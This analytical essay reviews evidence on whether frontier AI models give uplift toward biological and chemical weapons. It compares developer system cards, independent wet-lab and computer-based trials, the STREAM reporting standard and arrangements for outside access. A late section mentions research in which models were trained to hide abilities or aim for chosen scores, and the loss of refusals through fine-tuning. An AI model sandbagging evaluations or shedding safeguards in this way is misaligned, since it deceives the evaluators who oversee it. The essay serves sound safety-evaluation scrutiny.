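Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It kept the same biological safeguards on the general version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers who saw only the public evidence, agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2. The reviewers objected that the judgement depended on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. They also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one automated comparison, which could have made the model look weaker than it was.

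Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, had made a similar complaint about an earlier model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he accepted Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the company's assessment process was breaking down. One cause is that automated tests no longer distinguish well between models. Epoch AI notes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* that models have rapidly reached the top of most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. Developers then have to rely more on experts' opinions, which are harder for outsiders to check.

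Several other releases relied on earlier judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model didn't go beyond the company's most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used much the same reasoning, comparing that model with Fable 5. This saves a lot of testing, but a reviewer shouldn't count each card as a separate reassuring result, because if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may well be wrong about Opus 5.

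OpenAI had begun to take precautions without waiting for an experiment to prove the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI argued in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards. The company has also let outsiders test models before release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes benchmark tests and experts' assessments of one such model, but these don't compare people with and without the model.

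Developers sometimes revise their figures after publishing them. When Deloitte updated its rubric in 2025, it also rescored Anthropic's earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the new result was 1.53 times. Anthropic's June 2026 card corrected some of the automated scores for Opus 4.8 after the company found technical errors, although the changes were very small. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests on 9 September. Openly correcting a mistake is a good sign, but a committee that cites a system card should record the date of the version it read.

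The table lists the developers' main tests with human participants. The last two, from June 2026, had no comparison group working without the model.

| Study and model | Designer | Graders | Participants | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024: GPT-4 (helpful-only for biologists, standard for students) | OpenAI, with tasks by Gryphon Scientific | Gryphon Scientific, blinded | 50 biologists and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant after correction | Model already on sale; OpenAI called for more research |
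| Anthropic, 2024 wet-lab pilot: a version of Claude | Anthropic | Not named | 8 | No evidence of uplift | Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study |
| Anthropic, May 2025: Opus 4 without safeguards | Anthropic | Deloitte | 8–10 per group | 63% against 25% (2.53 times) | Release with stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025: early version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards | Anthropic | Deloitte | 8–10 per group | 42% against 25% (1.70 times) | Release with ordinary safeguards |
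| Anthropic, June 2026, chemical trial: early helpful-only Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Outside experts | 7 with the model, 3 without | Significant uplift reported | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not crossed; extra safeguards on Fable 5 |
| Anthropic, June 2026, biological scenario: early helpful-only Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Outside experts | Five teams of three | Moderate to high uplift reported by the teams; critical gaps in every plan | Same decision |
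| Anthropic, June 2026, crop exercise: Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with Frontier Design | Outside experts | Six pairs | Two of three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair | Same decision |

### What the companies gave up by reporting danger

Developers don't always report that their models are safe. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is the clearest example of a developer acting against its own interest, because the company could have cited its own threshold of 2.8 and released the model with ordinary safeguards. In June 2026 it also reported that a sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting hold of Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, which a company concerned only with its image would have been tempted to leave out.

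In a more embarrassing disclosure, Anthropic revealed in September 2026 that its biological filters had not covered its human feedback platforms for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had used those platforms. The disclosure concerned the company's safeguards, so it doesn't make its uplift figures more accurate, but it probably didn't help sales either.

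Other findings made it easier to release a model. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological threat "Low", and Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 ordinary safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic also judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons. Most importantly, Anthropic found that none of its most capable models had crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Anthropic has mostly warned about CB-1, the threshold that costs it less. It had built the CB-1 safeguards by May 2025, so classifying another model as CB-1 a year later required little new spending. CB-2 would probably have cost more, because the company was still developing its protections against that kind of threat. This pattern of warnings is only weak evidence of bias. A biased company might readily classify a model as CB-1 but resist classifying one as CB-2, but an honest company whose models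 were gradually improving would also report CB-1 first.

A warning about risk can also be good publicity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it advertised that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one published in *Science*. A warning that Mythos 5 might rival rare specialists reinforces that advertisement and supports Anthropic's reputation for caution, which may appeal to governments and large customers.

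A company's actions after a warning are better evidence of its sincerity than the warning itself. Fable 5's filters send users who ask about certain kinds of advanced biology to an older model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions set off the filters. A company that wanted only the publicity could have announced the danger and installed much narrower filters. But the broad filters also had a commercial purpose. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured broad coverage so it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would make the filters more precise later.

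No developer withheld a model because of these findings, though Anthropic limited full access to Mythos 5 to vetted users. A finding that led a developer to abandon a product would be much stronger evidence against bias. Still, the warnings suggest that these companies don't suppress every unwelcome result. The reassuring findings about CB-2 need closer checking, because an error in them would save the company more money and could do more damage.

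Evidence from outside biology gives some reason to worry about developers' reassuring conclusions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very low risk through automating research. In its original review, METR found that the company hadn't adequately supported that claim. This was a single review of a different kind of risk, but Anthropic has published more human trials than most developers.

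### No systematic comparison yet

Nobody appears to have systematically compared developer-run and independent uplift studies, as researchers have done for drug trials. The closest thing is a pair of experiments that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, happened to publish in January 2024. RAND concluded that AI models didn't increase the risk of a biological attack, while OpenAI thought GPT-4 might give biologists some help. The developer's conclusion was the more worrying one, which is the opposite of what sponsorship bias would predict if OpenAI wanted a reassuring result.

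One pair of studies can't settle much, especially when they differed in so many ways. RAND tested teams over a longer period, while OpenAI tested individuals. The biologists in OpenAI's study also had a helpful-only model, and OpenAI knew more than any outsider about how to use it. OpenAI suggested that several of these differences might explain the disagreement.

Simply counting results won't reveal bias until there are many more studies. Suppose 8 out of 10 developer-run studies were reassuring and only 5 out of 10 independent ones were. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. Even a clear difference might not be due to bias, because the developers' studies might have used newer models or harder tasks.

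A more informative test would follow Oostrom's work on antidepressants, which compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. A developer and an outside team could each run the same preregistered experiment on the same version of a model, with participants drawn from the same pool and one set of blinded graders. The developer would have to give the outside team access to its helpful-only model. Each team would also have to commit to publishing its results before it saw the other's.

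## Uplift experiments run outside the developers

Nobody appears to have run such a paired experiment yet, so a reviewer has to compare the developers' results with outside studies that used different tasks, participants and models. Only a few such studies exist, and the most important is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025.

### A summer in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run by Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

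Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the team chose low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

The team registered that outcome in advance, and the staff who tested the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Registration also lets readers see that the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, and that they replaced their planned significance test because so few people had succeeded. They did both before learning who had used the models, so they couldn't have known which group the changes would help.

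Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The people with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the people with models than of the others.

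Because the main analysis had so few successes, Hong and colleagues added one that combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio was above 1. A reviewer should trust this result less than one from an analysis planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who finished the core sequence.

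### What the null result leaves open

The trial was large for an uplift study but too small for a task this hard. When the researchers chose its size, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

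Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people with models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, slightly higher than the other group's.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Before the results came out, experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% without them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results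 and one another's forecasts.

Hong and colleagues still slightly overstate their result in the summary. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures, but the interval for the main outcome includes a doubling.

The participants' conditions also differed from an attacker's. They had a fully equipped room and a stock of materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain either. They did the tasks as separate exercises and didn't have to carry their own product from one stage to the next. But they weren't allowed to study the subject at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer.

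The result also can't be applied to later models. Participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 in August and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the experiment ended. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

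### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people attributed the null result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. If that was the main obstacle, a better chatbot might not help much, but if the models had given bad advice, newer ones could make a large difference.

To find out why LLMs had not uplifted novices in the lab, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before any hands-on work. A model could in principle have solved that part on a computer.

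By the trial's count, 56 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. Practical skill may explain less of that gap than it first appeared to, because many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the right materials but the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

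The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis also doesn't show that everyone who chose badly was following a model's advice, though the transcripts contained frequent wrong answers. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

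Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it comes from checking models' answers, which is closer to a benchmark test than an uplift study. Nobody appears to have published a randomised wet-lab trial of a 2026 model.

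### Ten employees and fifty-seven novices

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran a much smaller trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

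Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of those without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Even the gap on the first attempt is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, which may have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

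Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should focus more on how people use AI and where it fails them, and less on statistical significance. For example, when they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, volunteers repeatedly got instructions to press red buttons that didn't exist. The analysis of the Active Site transcripts supports their view, since it explained failures that the percentages couldn't. But a committee advising governments also needs to know how large the uplift is, which requires more than ten participants.

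Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task, either with or without models. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

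Novices using models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. The comparison favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices' higher scores may be due to the extra time.

More importantly, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Hindustan Times reported that on one virology test, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently didn't get all the help the models could give, so an uplift study can understate the help available to someone more skilled at using AI, even if the researchers do everything properly.

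According to Hindustan Times, the UK government's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That finding doesn't show how much better people perform with the models. Hong and colleagues list the institute's laboratory work among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

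### Who paid and who could say no

A study is independent if the developer of the tested model doesn't control its design, analysis or publication, regardless of who paid for it. All of these studies had some tie to the AI industry, though the ties differed.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. The money came from the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The trial is presumably the larger study that Anthropic said it had helped to sponsor. The developers' models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A model without these filters isn't necessarily a helpful-only model, because it can still refuse requests itself.

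Fifteen employees of six AI developers helped with the trial's design and operations. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. A ten-member advisory board, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication.

With one seat in ten, the Forum could argue for a delay or cuts, but it couldn't impose them unless the board needed unanimity. The board allowed the results to be published, but many developers would have welcomed them, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would have handled an alarming finding. On these facts the trial is still independent, although a reader would not learn of the industry's part in it from the paper's statement that its authors have no competing interests.

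Los Alamos paid for its pilot from its own research funds. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees gave technical assistance. One of them had led OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues disclosed all this and describe no role for OpenAI in the decision to publish, but OpenAI could have refused to provide access. Los Alamos also has an interest in the result, since evidence that AI could help people make weapons supports the case for more research at a national security laboratory.

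Scale AI employees led the study of computer-based tasks, working with researchers from SecureBio and two universities. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. The participants used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with their safeguards on, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. Scale AI would have had an employer's usual influence over its staff's research. It might have benefited from an alarming result, because companies that worry about their models buy more testing.

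The study's first author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The move came months after publication and doesn't discredit the paper, which was unflattering to OpenAI's safeguards. But it shows how small the field is. A rule that excluded anyone who might later work for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to run these experiments.

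Government funding won't necessarily make a lab independent of AI developers. In 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies contribute the full amount, two thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab may need to assess.

Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money to pay for regular trials, or that government institutes could run them. A common fund would make researchers less dependent on any single company but still dependent on the industry. Tobacco companies jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research, and their lawyers picked some of its projects. A pooled fund would be safer if the companies paid in advance and had no say over the design or publication of the trials.

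Governments could also afford to fund such trials themselves. The Active Site trial cost less than a tenth of the estimated median cost of a late-stage, industry-funded drug trial. Righetti thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, as a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a running trial is fairly cheap.

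But researchers would still need a developer's permission to test a model with its filters off or before its release. A developer can therefore influence the outside evidence by deciding which studies are possible, even if it doesn't change any results.

### The task explains more than the funder

Grouping the results by task shows a clearer pattern than grouping them by who ran the study.

| Kind of task | Who ran it | Models | Result |
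|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Active Site | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Laboratory work | Los Alamos | OpenAI's o1 | 3 of 5 finished first time with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| Laboratory work | Anthropic | A 2024 version of Claude | No evidence of uplift among eight people |
| Written plan | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 63% with the model, 25% without |
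| Written questions | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Biologists' accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10, students' up 0.25 |
| Problems on a computer | Scale AI and SecureBio | Several from mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with models |

None of the three laboratory studies, one of which was Anthropic's, found clear uplift. The two clearest effects came from tasks done on paper or a computer, one in a developer's study and one in an outsider's. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial, the laboratory trial and the computer-based study could use some of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, though only 11% of those in the computer-based study used that model. With models from about the same time, people did far better than the comparison group at written work and about the same at the full laboratory sequence.

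OpenAI's written test probably found so little uplift because it used an older model, GPT-4. The models in the computer-based study were about two years newer, and participants could use several at once to check one model's answers against another's.

The outside estimate for computer-based tasks, 4.16, is higher than Anthropic's 2.53 for Opus 4. This difference doesn't show that sponsorship bias led Anthropic to play down the risk. The highest ratio possible in Anthropic's test was 4, so it couldn't have produced 4.16 whoever ran it. The two confidence intervals also overlap.

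The studies also differed in who took part and how researchers drew out the models' abilities. OpenAI tested trained biologists as well as students, while the outside researchers tested beginners. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of general training in using AI, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. A photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Anthropic removed the safeguards from Opus 4, while Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place.

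After allowing for all this, little is left for funding to explain, though it may still have had an effect. In the drug trials where a commercial funder could influence the work, the average exaggeration was about 12%. The 95% interval for a typical task in the Active Site trial runs from a 26% reduction to well over a doubling. Studies this imprecise can't detect or rule out a 12% bias.

Bias may be easier to see in the wording of a study's conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that Reflection ran on its own model, Beam. Ten novices used Beam to plan a dangerous biological project, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the result wasn't statistically significant, that the sample was small and that one participant's score was an outlier. It still concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

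The trial couldn't support that conclusion even with thousands of participants, because everyone had an AI model. If both models had doubled a novice's score, the two groups would still have looked the same. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether Beam gives people more help than they could already get elsewhere. Reflection says it has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models.

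Romero-Severson and colleagues had a similarly weak result and said only that it was consistent with uplift. Generalising from this contrast would be unfair, though, because Anthropic was just as careful about its eight-person pilot.

### Weaknesses that a change of funder won't fix

Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who run uplift studies and identified nine recurring problems. Two of the paper's ten authors also co-authored the Active Site trial, and two others helped design or run it, so the list probably reflects some of what they learned from that trial. The problems apply equally to studies by developers and by outsiders. It helps a reviewer to know whether each problem makes uplift look larger or smaller than it is.

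Some problems tend to hide uplift, such as secret use of AI in the comparison group. Active Site blocked AI tools on its network and kept the groups in separate rooms, which also made it harder to share what they had learned. Four people in the internet group still admitted to occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Results also understate AI's potential when participants don't know how to use it well, as the computer-based study showed. Training helps, but the right amount depends on whether the researcher wants to measure uplift for an average person today or a practised one next year.

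Expectations can push the result the other way, because participants know whether they have a model, and those without one may get discouraged and try less hard. During the Active Site trial, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less impressed with it. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which suggests that disappointment didn't distort the result much.

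Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers may be more or less able than a real attacker, and probably have different motives. Researchers also have to substitute safe tasks for dangerous ones, and can't easily check how closely the two match. Missing details in published reports make all of these problems harder to judge.

Paskov and colleagues consider only one of the nine to be specific to AI systems like these, namely that the model being tested can change during the study. The usual remedy is to test a single fixed version, which gives a clear result about a model that may be obsolete by the time the result is read. Adding new releases as they appear, as Active Site did, keeps the test more current, but the result is then an average over several models.

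Rigorous trials also take longer than developers' release schedules usually allow. Righetti notes that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four frontier models came out while his trial was running. He proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before its release.

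Even after a perfect trial, the reviewer would have to decide how much uplift is dangerous, and Hong and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed answer. The forecasters who predicted their results said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that models made success five times as likely. This is a rough judgement, but it gives a reviewer something to compare the next result with, and the forecasters made it before anyone knew that result.

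## What developers disclose and what outsiders can test

Readers could find the weak points in the Active Site trial because its researchers had registered their plan and published results for each task. Developers' system cards often leave out such details, which makes it hard to tell a good test from a poor one. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, meant to make these gaps easier to spot. They first consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

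### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability the test is about, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking scheme, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the methods for drawing out its best performance |
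| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison if there are no human scores |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement |

If a developer decides which scores are worrying only after seeing the results, it can nearly always reassure itself. STREAM therefore asks whether the developer decided this beforehand. In one of its sample answers, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that the model has them, and would lead to more testing.

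STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with a bad test. A high score is therefore even weaker evidence of a fair result than the quality ratings on which company drug trials score so well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They wanted criteria that different readers would apply in the same way, and readers can agree much more easily on whether a system card gives the number of questions than on whether the questions are good. With a full report, though, specialists can look for the flaws themselves.

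STREAM also covers only benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to apply to uplift studies too, but say the standard isn't sufficient for those studies and offer only preliminary guidance on them in an appendix.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write STREAM, used it to grade the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate STREAM, so the grades show what the developers chose to report, not whether they ignored a standard.

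OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies had different strengths. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test that all three used, and the other two gave human experts' scores on it. If a developer had copied the best practice from all three cards, it would have at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them in full. (The total is apparently 23 instead of 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking.)

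Reed and colleagues use three examples to show how much an omission can matter. In one, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the rest. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of one test.

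In the o3 example, OpenAI used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have stopped distinguishing between good models. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed that advice, but it could have warned readers that the format it used might hide an improvement.

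Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported a score on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no sample question. The score is very hard to interpret because readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

None of the cards satisfied the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these gaps: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating.

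The comparison is small, and the researchers chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some of the grading required judgement, although the researchers settled disagreements together and let the companies comment. The comparison excluded uplift studies, so the grades don't apply to trials such as Anthropic's test of Opus 4.

Nobody appears to have published a second version of STREAM or a similar comparison of 2026 system cards, but broader guidance has appeared. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general reporting scheme for AI tests, includes a way to publish corrections, which would help with the revised figures in developers' cards. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists uplift studies as a separate type of evaluation.

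### Which details are dangerous to publish?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg of Epoch AI looked at the biological tests of eight developers. They found no published information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether those companies had run any. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and a smaller model. Even with the most open companies, Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than take the results on trust.

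Some of this secrecy is sensible. A full set of questions and model answers could serve as a manual for causing harm, and a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help someone else get past them. Publishing test questions can also make the test less reliable, because later models may learn the answers in training. In an article summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends explaining a test's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards.

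Other omissions have no security benefit. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores in its trial of Opus 4, so readers can't be certain that the upper threshold was unreachable. Publishing that range wouldn't help an attacker, and neither would publishing the number of participants, the testers' qualifications, the confidence interval or the date the company set its threshold.

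Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, is harder to disclose. Readers need to know how much effort the developer put into it, but a detailed account could help attackers or competitors. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and print that organisation's statement in the system card. STREAM then doesn't penalise the developer for leaving those details out. This would work well for a reviewer who trusts the organisation, provided it saw everything relevant.

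When developers leave out details of their tests, both alarming and reassuring claims based on those tests are weaker. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

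### What only the developer can do

Outsiders couldn't repeat a developer's experiment even if the developer reported it better. The developer has the model months before anyone else, and can remove its safeguards, train it further and see how customers use it. Outside researchers who lack this access will usually underestimate the uplift.

Even outsiders who get early access to a model often receive it only shortly before release, which leaves them little time to learn how to get the best results from it.

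Refusals also lower the measured uplift. If a model raises people's scores by two points when it helps them, but the version on sale refuses three participants in ten, the average uplift will be 1.4 points. That figure is right for ordinary users, but it understates what an attacker could gain by getting around the safeguards. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model.

The developer's staff also know which prompts and tools suit the model, and can let it work for longer on each question. An outsider with a standard account may judge a model incapable when it would have succeeded with better software around it. But access doesn't guarantee a thorough test. OpenAI had complete access to o3 and found no improvement on the virology test, while SecureBio, which knew the test better, found a gain of nine percentage points.

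Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can remove a model's refusals or make it better at biology, so a study without it may miss abilities that someone with a stolen copy could bring out. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that researchers testing an open-weight model need at least as much freedom to modify it as its users will have. They also suggest testing some other models in the same way in case their weights leak. Outsiders can test released open-weight models much more thoroughly than closed ones, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them.

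A developer's usage records contain information that no laboratory study can produce. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and the company couldn't be sure whether anyone intended harm. Anthropic said that AI providers can see real-world use that governments and intergovernmental organisations can't. This is true of models that run only on the company's servers, though the claim also serves the developer's interests.

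Without such records, an outside test could understate or overstate the risk. Volunteers may be less persistent than the people who actually seek this help, which would make uplift look too small. A volunteer can also finish a task that would have got a real customer's account suspended, which would make the product look more dangerous than it is.

Outsiders also have to trust that the developer has given them the model it describes. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which people trained models to hide particular abilities or aim for a chosen score. Volkswagen did something similar when it manipulated diesel emissions tests, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as an example of corporate deception. No comparable case has come to light in biological tests of AI, but an evaluator who can inspect the company's own systems has a better chance of noticing one.

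### Access on SecureBio's terms

Some arrangements give outsiders better access and are meant to protect their independence. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before release. A government institute can use classified information and doesn't need developers' fees. But these agreements were voluntary, so the institute depended on the companies' continued cooperation. Ho and Berg also note that outside tests have been less frequent than the developers' own, and that in two cases the evaluators didn't name the models. A committee can't use those results to check a particular company's claim.

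The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described outside assessments in its August 2025 *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". In practice, the developer has usually decided when an outside assessment is appropriate.

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, has published unusually clear terms for its assessments. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers which versions it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. It also keeps some questions secret from everyone, so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the questions developers have seen.

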